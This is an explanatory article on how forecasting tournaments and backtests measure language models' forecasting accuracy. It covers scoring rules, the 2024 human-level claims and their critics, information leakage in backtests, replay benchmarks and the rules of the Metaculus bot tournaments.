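# Forecasting tournaments as a test of how well language models predict events

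## What a forecasting tournament measures and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting tournament is a competition in which entrants assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The questions tend to be concrete, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing before a certain date or how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Entrants can be people, teams or computer programs. Since 2023, researchers have used these tournaments to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare them with the most skilled human forecasters.

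### Where the tournaments came from

Intelligence analysts have long expressed uncertainty in words, which their readers often misunderstand. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues retell a case from 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success. They reported "a fair chance", which President Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds than that.

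From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at putting numbers on such judgments. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that the topics included naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, and that teams could use any methods they liked. The teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. The benchmark was the simple average of a separate group's forecasts, and a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that the winning team improved on it by about 70%.

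That team was the Good Judgment Project, which Mellers and Tetlock helped to lead. Thousands of volunteers gave it over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. At the end of each year, the project selected its top 2% and called them superforecasters. If luck explained their scores, they should have fallen back toward the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues found that they stayed accurate year after year, with an average error about half that of untrained volunteers. Some of that gap must come from how the project treated them, since it also put superforecasters in teams together. The winning team reported these results itself, though IARPA (2017) has released the forecasts for others to check. Still, the superforecasters' sustained accuracy is the best reason to think that a tournament measures a skill, and it is why they now serve as a human benchmark for AI.

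### One question from wording to resolution

Metaculus is a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for bots, which are programs that forecast without human help. One of its smaller questions was *Will OpenAI, Anthropic, or Perplexity run an ad at the Super Bowl* (2025).

In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus tells question writers to make the title match the conditions for resolution (the official decision on how the question turned out) and to leave tedious detail to the fine print. For a question about advertising, that detail might cover whether a regional broadcast or a spot before kick-off counts. Metaculus likens the resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

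The question opened on 3 February 2025 and closed the same day, after which nobody could change a forecast. Twenty-six forecasters had answered, and the community forecast, a median, was 20%. On 10 February the question resolved Yes. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They can also declare it ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if one of its assumptions has failed. In both cases nobody gets a score.

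So the community gave 20% to something that happened. How bad that is depends on the scoring rule.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Tournament organisers average it over all questions. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

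The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, with a perfect forecast scoring 0 and all others scoring below 0.

| Forecast | Event happens? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | ln 0.70 = −0.36 |
| 70% | No | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 | ln 0.30 = −1.20 |
| 95% | Yes | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | ln 0.95 = −0.05 |
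| 95% | No | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 | ln 0.05 = −3.00 |

The Super Bowl forecast of 20% works out at a Brier score of 0.64 and a log score of −1.61.

Raising a forecast from 70% to 95% improves the Brier score by about 0.09 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.41 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves a forecaster's expected score only if they think the event is more than 82.5% likely.

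The log score penalizes mistakes made with near certainty much more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to the log score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't. The same mistake worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which is one reason Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. A bot that is usually sensible but occasionally certain of something false can therefore have a respectable Brier score and a terrible log score.

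Some published Brier scores are twice as large as others for the same forecast because they include the squared errors for both "yes" and "no" instead of just one. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, confirms that this doubles the score on a two-way question. Even specialists confuse the two versions. Mellers and colleagues score a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power, write out the two-term sum, and give the total as 0.16, which is the one-term score. The correct total for the sum they wrote is 0.32.

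### Why simpler scores fail

Both scores are proper scoring rules: a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report exactly what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score the proof is short. If she believes the probability is p and reports f, her expected score is

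p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, only when f = p.

The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from chance. If an event's true probability is 70%, a forecaster who forecasts exactly 70% will still get a Brier score of 0.21 on average.

Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence, even though it looks like a more natural measure than squared error. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f, her expected error is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, which simplifies to p + f(1 − 2p). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that this is a straight line in f, so the best report is always at one end, 0% or 100%. Someone who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 if she reports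 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a different flaw. Honest forecasts score as well as exaggerated ones, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit. High accuracy is also easy to reach when most questions resolve the same way. In Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved No, so a program that always answered "No" would have been 80% accurate.

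The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) define a forecaster as calibrated when the events she calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is desirable but not sufficient. A program that answered 20% to every yes/no question in that same Metaculus tournament would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. To score below 0.16, it would have had to make that distinction. Proper scores measure both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

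Under a proper score, honest forecasts have the best expected score but not always the best chance of finishing first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for correlated questions. Suppose the answers to twenty questions all depend on which of two candidates wins an election, and each has a 50% chance. An entrant who honestly answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. An entrant who picks a winner and answers 0% or 100% accordingly has a much worse expected score of 0.5, but also has a 50% chance of getting a perfect 0 and taking first place. Metaculus typically gives less weight to questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated, and describes its tournament scoring as essentially proper when there are enough independent questions.

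### Comparing two forecasters

Some questions are much harder than others, so forecasters' average scores on different sets of questions are weak evidence of who is better. The simplest remedy is a paired comparison, in which both forecasters answer the same questions and the analyst averages the differences between their scores on each question.

Metaculus does this with a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives examples comparing bots with Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track record. On whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the pros gave a probability of 78% and the bots 20%. The answer was No, an outcome to which the bots had given 80% and the pros 22%, so the bots' score was 100 × ln(0.80/0.22),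 or about 129. On whether youth unemployment in China would exceed 18% in August 2024, the pros gave 6% and the bots 62%. It did, so the bots' score was 100 × ln(0.62/0.06), or about 234.

Metaculus chose those two questions because they were among the bots' biggest wins, so on their own they make the bots look far better than the pros. According to the same page, the pros were ahead in every season up to then.

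The peer score is 100 times the average difference between one entrant's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so zero is average. The community's 20% forecast on the Super Bowl advertisement was poor, but it earned a peer score of 27.3 because the other forecasts were worse on average.

Any such average depends partly on which questions the organisers happened to ask. The standard error estimates how much it would bounce around if they could draw fresh sets of similar questions again and again. To get it, divide the standard deviation of the per-question differences by the square root of the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either side of the average, and intervals built this way contain the true long-run difference 95% of the time. (The formula assumes independent questions. If many of them turn on the same event, the real uncertainty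 is larger.)

In the spring of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of pros on 99 shared questions. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval includes zero, so the result does not establish that the pros were better. It does not establish a tie either, because the data are consistent with a true gap of four points in the pros' favour or two points in the bots' favour. One more upset as large as the one on the Chinese unemployment question would have moved the average by over two points, enough to change the winner.

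### Why test language models this way

The main attraction of a forecasting tournament is that the events have not happened yet, so their outcomes cannot be in any language model's training data. Published test questions tend to end up in that data, so a high score on an ordinary exam may come partly from memory. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger make this argument in *How well can large language models predict the future?* for ForecastBench, the continuously running test that they maintain at the Forecasting Research Institute.

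Forecasting also draws on several abilities at once, which Metaculus' *FutureEval* lists as information retrieval, world modeling and judgment under uncertainty. On the Chinese question, a bot had to find out that youth unemployment had just jumped, decide whether the jump would last, and choose a number that wouldn't score too badly if it was wrong. Bastani and colleagues' claim that forecasting is a valuable proxy for general intelligence seems to go beyond the present evidence. A single score doesn't show which ability a bot lacked, and Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that success on current forecasting benchmarks carries over even to forecasting in general.

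The comparison with humans is more reliable, since superforecasters and professionals can answer the same questions as the models under the same rules. A model that forecast better than the best people could also outscore them, which isn't possible on a test that people can already ace. Early in 2026 superforecasters scored 70.6 on ForecastBench's Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which constant answers of 50% earn 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Nobody will reach 100, because of the chance term p(1 − p), and nobody knows how far above 70.6 the highest achievable score lies. Unlike many test-taking skills, forecasting is also useful in itself, because governments and businesses regularly act on guesses about the future.

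The main drawback of a live tournament is the time it takes. Bastani and colleagues need about 50 days of forecasts to rank a new model reliably, and questions with distant deadlines take months or years to resolve, by which point the developer may have replaced the model. Skilled human forecasters are also scarce and slow, which is why the ten professionals in the spring 2026 comparison answered only a third of the bots' 297 questions. Outcomes are noisy too, so a good forecast often scores worse than a bad one on a single question, and it takes many questions to tell them apart. Paleka and colleagues call the live test the gold standard but impractical for rapid evaluation. Researchers who want faster results have therefore turned to backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that are already over, and have had to trust that no news of the outcome leaks through.

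## Why tests on past events misled: the 2024 claims of human-level forecasting

In 2024 four research teams reported that language models could forecast about as well as a human crowd, or better. Their evidence came mainly from backtests on events that were already over, and it was much weaker than the claims in their papers' titles. The reports spread quickly, and a Twitter thread about one got more than half a million views in two days.

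### The claims and their critics

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), was the most careful of the four. Their system searched the news and had language models reason about what it found. On questions from five forecasting platforms, its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the system achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement over that baseline.

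FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which appeared that September, praises the method but objects to the abstract, according to which the system "nears" the crowd and sometimes surpasses it. Elsewhere in the paper, Halawi and colleagues themselves treat a difference of 0.02 as large. (FutureSearch is an AI forecasting company and declared a conflict of interest, since simple systems that beat the best humans would make much of its own work obsolete.)

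Phan, Khoja and colleagues (2024) went further in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a report from the Center for AI Safety. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two prompts and a basic search tool. On 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, it scored 0.0999 (lower is better), slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts but not the crowd's.

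The method they used, Platt scaling, converts each forecast p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. The constants come from fitting earlier forecasts to outcomes. With constants of 1.5 and 0, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. This is a legitimate way to improve a forecaster that hedges too much, but crowds can hedge too much as well, and FutureSearch suggests that a fair test would apply the method to both the models' and the crowd's forecasts.

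The lead was also only 0.0018. If the gap between the two sides' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of just 0.1, the standard error over 177 questions would be about 0.0075, four times the lead. Danny Halawi, lead author on the earlier paper, tried the system on other questions and reported that the result did not replicate. His test was informal, but a failure to replicate is unsurprising with a lead that small.

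FutureSearch found different problems in the other two papers. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) compared human forecasts from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts from an unspecified later date, and relied on Google's date filter to hide the news in between from the model. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) counted two groups as equally accurate if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a program that always answered 50%, which scores 0.25, would have counted as equally accurate.

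FutureSearch concluded that AI systems could probably beat average forecasters, and perhaps experienced ones, but were very unlikely to be nearly as accurate as the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus users. Live results soon supported this conclusion, as Metaculus's professionals stayed ahead of the bots throughout the following year.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Recalibration and small samples are problems for any tournament. Backtests also have a problem with leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Some leakage comes from how the questions are chosen.

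A backtest can only include questions whose answers are already known, and this sometimes gives the answer away. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. For example, in 2021 it would have been reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if that question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be No. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and the only answer that could have been known by 2024 was Yes. In another dataset the share was at least 10%.

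If a model got a perfect score on 3.8% of questions and would otherwise have scored 0.179 on them, its overall Brier score would improve by about 0.007. That is too little to make a poor forecaster good, but more than enough to produce a lead of 0.0018. Organisers can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

Questions written from later news reports have a related flaw, because news rarely covers what didn't happen. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. That dataset's creators tried to compensate by altering details to produce similar questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that weak classifiers could still get over 80% of its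 yes/no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them.

### Search engines that return the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, and most backtests have relied on a search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the forecast date, but the filter works poorly. The Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the group and restricted the results to January to September of that year, they got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize.

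*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages that reveal the answer to a forecasting question. The researchers collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with Google's date filter set to exclude anything from after the question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo. The model's ratings matched human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

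The later information arrived in several ways:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches through 2023.
- **Related articles.** A news story from 2016 had a sidebar with a snippet about a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline running to 2025 with no war on it.

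The same team then tested how leaks affect forecasts on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. With only clean pages, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242, barely better than always answering 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it scored 0.108. The effect would be smaller in a typical backtest, since the researchers chose only questions with a leak, but the result shows that a few leaking pages can make a nearly useless forecaster look excellent.

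Tao, Li and Fan (2026) ran an even more direct test in *FORECASTGYM*. They recorded search results while questions were still open. After the events, they repeated the same searches for 60 questions with each search service's date filter on, and gave both sets of results to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
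| Tavily, filtered search afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered search afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered search afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% for recorded results is mostly facts that were already public and false alarms from the language model used to detect leaks. The rest of the table is hard to explain without leaks, because the model and the queries were the same in every row, yet searching after the event improved the Brier score by up to 0.144.

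These results bear on a more careful claim from 2025, made in a technical report by Alur, Stadie and colleagues. Their system, the AIA Forecaster, has several agents (language models that can search and read in many steps) research a question before a supervisor model reconciles their forecasts. On two rounds of ForecastBench that had already resolved, it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. At that rate, an agent that looks at 100 results per question would run into one or two leaks each time. Many of those may be harmless, but El Lahib and colleagues' model improved from 0.244 without search to 0.129 with an average of 2.6 revealing pages. The claim to match superforecasters rests on the backtest, because Alur and colleagues' live test, on 64 prediction markets, included no superforecasters.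 They also say the live test was too small to distinguish their system's accuracy from the market's.

### Rankings and memories shaped by later events

Even if every page in the search results is old, later events may have influenced which pages the search engine chose. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, even though Wuhan is a city of many millions. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, an odd match for that date until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The researchers can't prove that later events caused these rankings, and they don't estimate how much a forecaster would gain from them. But the problem is hard to fix by filtering, since each page is fine on its own. They suggest simple keyword search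 or older ranking models, though these give worse results.

Information about later events can also leak through a model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data supposedly ends, to warn users that answers may be out of date, but they don't promise that the data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly said that the two had met on 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. A model's hidden instructions can also reveal later events. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

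A model doesn't necessarily remember events from a period it was trained on. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without search, on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on events. The four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 (lower is better) on events from before 2025, which were well within their training data, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on events resolved from mid-2025 onward. If they had recalled many outcomes, they should have done much better on the older events. The comparison is imperfect because three of those four models have training cutoffs later than the date the paper uses to define "post-cutoff" events. Still, the poor scores on older events suggest that models often fail to recall an outcome when given only the question.

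Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not make it behave as if it didn't know. The safe rule is to test a model only on events that happen after its release, so testers have to wait for those events.

### What live questions fix

A live evaluation prevents all of these leaks, because the outcomes do not exist yet and a question's inclusion in the test gives no clue to how it will turn out.

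A model can still copy human forecasts that it finds online, the questions can be unrepresentative, and the organisers can record the wrong answer. If people forecast on Monday and the model on Friday, the model also has the advantage of four more days of news. FutureSearch found this timing flaw in Hsieh and colleagues' comparison.

Besides taking time, live tests make it hard to tell whether a change to a system improved it. A developer who changes a prompt and enters the next tournament gets different questions and different news, so a better score may not be due to the new prompt. No one can go back and run a new model under the old conditions, either. Even a published system can become impossible to rerun. Another team tried to test Halawi and colleagues' forecaster later in 2024 but couldn't, because Google had withdrawn the news search interface that the system depended on.

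### Saving the web before the answer arrives

Newer backtests, often called replay benchmarks, are designed to control what information the model can access. One approach is to save web pages while the questions are still open. FutureSearch did this in 2025 for Bench to the Future, which has 299 questions and tens of thousands of pages for each. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes FutureSearch's successor to that benchmark, with 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,000 pages for each. Agents can search and read as they would online, but only within the saved pages.

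Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best of four leading models, with a Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.151 and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.165. Liptay and colleagues then gave all four the same research summaries and blocked them from searching. Gemini led with 0.141 and Opus's score worsened to 0.153, so Opus's advantage had come from finding better information rather than from judging it better. An ordinary live tournament can't separate these two skills, because each system does its own research.

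Replays also help people study mistakes without hindsight. One question asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week. Opus gave 72%, largely because the union's president had said there would be "no going back". A more elaborate FutureSearch system, using the same stored pages, gave 30%, citing progress in the talks and the grace period the union usually allowed the government. The union did not declare such a strike. Because the second system had identified the warning signs in advance, the reviewers could be fairly confident that Opus had made an avoidable error and not just been unlucky.

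Even with saved pages, hindsight can affect the ranking of search results because Google's current search determines their order. The questions also become less useful as models are trained on later data. Only months after the questions resolved, Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to know things that nobody knew in October 2025.

### Filtering the live web

The alternative is to let agents search today's web and filter the results. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. A language model checks every search result and page, and removes anything that postdates the question or reveals the answer. On 61 past questions, five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted search, and between 23 and 35 with the filter on.

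Some of that drop may not be leakage. The filter is given the correct answer, so it can remove genuine predictions because they turned out to be right. In one case it removed a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point this out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* and use a reviewer that is given neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether the page was public by the forecast date. Their benchmark, FABench, combines this screened search with an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date, which it ranks using only information from the archive.

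If later information were getting past the reviewer, agents with web search should do much better than agents with only the archive, which can't leak. On 287 questions set at 1 July 2026, the archive alone provided about four-fifths of the benefit of using both sources, and the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant for any model. This is good evidence against heavy leakage through search, although the reviewer may still miss the occasional page. Hindsight could still have influenced the question set, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some questions with the outcomes visible.

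### Replaying prediction markets

Tests on past events can use prediction markets as a human benchmark, because the market price at any past moment can serve as a forecast based on the information available then. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens implies a forecast of roughly 30%.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays 216 Polymarket questions against a fixed archive of 18 million Reddit posts and comments. Each has an exact timestamp, and the database returns only those from before the forecast date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine small open-weight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped with sports and awards but made forecasts about entertainment much worse. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, which very few songs do. The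 models mostly answered No without Reddit and were right, but when they had access to it, they treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would reach number one.

The average benefit is probably inflated because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won. Wang and colleagues rightly object that this favours questions that can already be answered from the archive. Reddit is less reliable on questions in general, so the entertainment result may be the more useful warning.

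ForecastGym, the benchmark behind the table above, excludes later pages and later search rankings by storing exactly what four search services returned every two days while the questions were open. The first set has 150 questions from September 2026, of which 144 have settled. On those 144, the market scored 0.176 just before the events. The four models that Tao and colleagues ranked scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and all were significantly worse than the market over the full period. Switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Because the search results are stored in advance, the models can't run follow-up searches of their own.

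Models did better against the market in FABench. On its 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six of the eight models scored close to the market, and the best three did slightly better than it. The models and questions differ, and 54 questions are too few to establish a tie, but the freedom to search may partly explain the better results. When Tao and colleagues examined the largest gaps between the models and the market, they attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missing public information as to misreading. FABench's agents could make up to 100 searches and page visits per question, and without any, they all did worse than the market.

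### Do replays agree with live results?

A replay can apparently help developers tell better systems from worse ones. The best evidence for this so far comes from Chai and colleagues, who report a strong correlation between scores under their filter and scores on FutureX, a live benchmark that releases new questions every week. They also used the filter to evaluate their own forecasting system, which ranked first on FutureX's eight-week leaderboard by 17 June 2026.

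That correlation is not enough to support a claim of human-level forecasting, because a replay could rank all the systems correctly and still overstate how well each one forecasts. This might not matter to developers choosing between two prompts. But the human forecasts in these comparisons were made before the outcome, when no information about it could leak, so even a small leak shared by all the models biases the comparison in their favour.

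### Checking forecasts for logical consistency

Another shortcut is to check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, which can be done before the outcomes are known. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into ten tests. They ask a model related questions separately and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against its answers, whatever happens. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

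−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers use that value as the threshold for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed the test on more than half of the question pairs.

Across about a dozen forecasters, more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation between overall inconsistency and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The best single test checked whether the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equalled the chance of both. Its correlation reached 0.92 on one set of questions, but that probably overstates the relationship, because it was the highest of many correlations calculated on few models. Other tests did much worse. The test of whether the chances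 of an event happening and not happening add up to 1 had a correlation of 0.60 on questions from forecasting platforms and −0.36 on questions generated from news.

Consistency and accuracy are related partly because stronger models tend to be better at both. Consistency is also easy to fake, since a program that answers 50% to every question passes the test for opposites perfectly. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted tests but did not reliably improve on the other tests or in Brier score. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for identifying bad forecasters than for confirming good ones. Their main advantage is that they can be used before a question resolves. The team has released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which neither a backtest nor a live tournament can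 score yet.

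## How the Metaculus bot tournaments are run

Metaculus launched a series of live tournaments for bots in July 2024 and has called it FutureEval since February 2026. The first four tournaments were quarterly, with $30,000 in prizes each. Metaculus now runs three a year, with $50,000 in prizes each. The field began with 55 bots, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) counts 274 in the latest season. Metaculus has changed the rules several times, often to close a loophole.

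### One season's rules

Between 7 January and 15 April 2026, Metaculus asked 327 questions and scored 297, annulling the other 30. Outside developers entered 111 of the 173 bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. Just over half the questions were yes/no, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. Another 31% had numeric answers, such as the average US petrol price in April, and the rest were multiple choice.

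Each week's questions opened one at a time, every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. The short window makes it hard for people to pass off their own forecasts as the bot's. In 2024 the questions had opened every morning at 10:30 New York time and stayed open for 24 hours, which gave developers plenty of time to check and improve a bot's answer. Metaculus switched to random opening times and some windows of an hour or two in January 2025. Its stated reason was to reinforce the principle of "no human in the loop" (christian, 2025, *AI Forecasting Benchmark*).

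Under the 2024 Metaculus rules, a developer's own opinion about a question must not influence the bot's forecast. Developers may change their bots during the season and test them on closed questions, but they may not preview a bot's answer to an open question and then adjust the bot. Metaculus can't easily detect previewing, so it relies largely on the schedule to prevent it. A developer would have to preview the answer and adjust the bot within 90 minutes, as often at night as during the day. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* page adds that every forecast needs a comment explaining the reasoning, and that developers must let Metaculus staff inspect their code. Each user can enter only one bot for prizes, which stops developers from entering many variants and winning with the luckiest one.

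A bot could also do well by copying people's forecasts. According to christian, the Metaculus community forecast would have finished second among the bots in the last quarter of 2024. Several of the prize-winning developers interviewed for *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) had their bots start from the community forecast until Metaculus cut off access to it. Metaculus also keeps the Pro forecasters' tournament private until it is over.

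Bots can still draw on human opinion when these forecasts are hidden. The 2024 rules let them use public forecasts from other sites, and some of the developers Dhawka and colleagues interviewed used prices from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. One developer found this hard to do well because the markets rarely have exactly the same question as the tournament.

The pros answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each one, and the bots had the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides had the same deadline. This mostly avoids the timing flaw that FutureSearch found in one of the 2024 backtests, though a pro who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast would still rely on older news.

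Metaculus scores bots only on the forecast standing when a question closes. Elsewhere on the site, it usually averages a forecaster's score over the whole time the question is open, with zero for any time before the first forecast. That would reward speed in a 90-minute window, because a bot that spent 45 minutes on research would get half as many points as one that gave the same answer immediately.

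The lower weights for correlated questions, which limit how much a bot can gain from one lucky guess, made little difference in the spring. According to Metaculus, the same ten bots would have taken the top ten places without them, but the bots in eighth and tenth would have swapped places.

Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, and a bot gets zero for any question it doesn't answer. If the ranking used average scores, a bot could place high by getting lucky on a few questions and then stopping. One bot in the spring had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. Prize money is proportional to the square of the total score, so a bot with twice as many points as another wins four times as much.

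### Working out a peer score

The points in these totals are peer scores, which measure how far a bot's log score is above or below the other bots' average. Suppose bots A, B and C give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.223, −0.511 and −0.916. The average for B and C is −0.714, so A's peer score is

100 × (−0.223 + 0.714) ≈ 49.

The same calculation gives scores of 5.9 for B and −54.9 for C. The three scores always add up to zero because each difference counts once for one bot and once against another.

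If the bots face a harder question and each gives half as much probability to the actual outcome as before, each log score falls by ln 2, or about 0.693. The differences between the log scores stay the same, so the peer scores do too.

| Bot | Original question | Harder question | Original question, with D replacing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, scores 49.0 | 40%, scores 49.0 | 80%, scores 8.5 |
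| B | 60%, scores 5.9 | 30%, scores 5.9 | 60%, scores −34.7 |
| C | 40%, scores −54.9 | 20%, scores −54.9 | did not enter |
| D | did not enter | did not enter | 90%, scores 26.2 |

Peer scores are useful because the difficulty of the questions varies from season to season, and this affects them much less than it affects scores against a fixed baseline of 50%. At the end of 2024, the bots' baseline scores were lower than in the previous quarter. Metaculus attributed the fall to its decision to ask more uncertain questions, and points out that a perfect forecaster would average 100 on the baseline scale if every outcome were certain and 0 if every outcome were a coin flip. Question difficulty still has some effect on peer scores. If every bot forecasts 98% and the event happens, for example, the question barely separates them, however skilled they are.

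The last column of the table shows the drawback of this method. When a stronger bot replaces C, A's score drops from 49.0 to 8.5 even though A's forecast hasn't changed. In a field of 173, one new entrant hardly affects the scores, but a general improvement in the field does. A peer score of 15 therefore doesn't represent the same skill in 2026 as it did in 2024.

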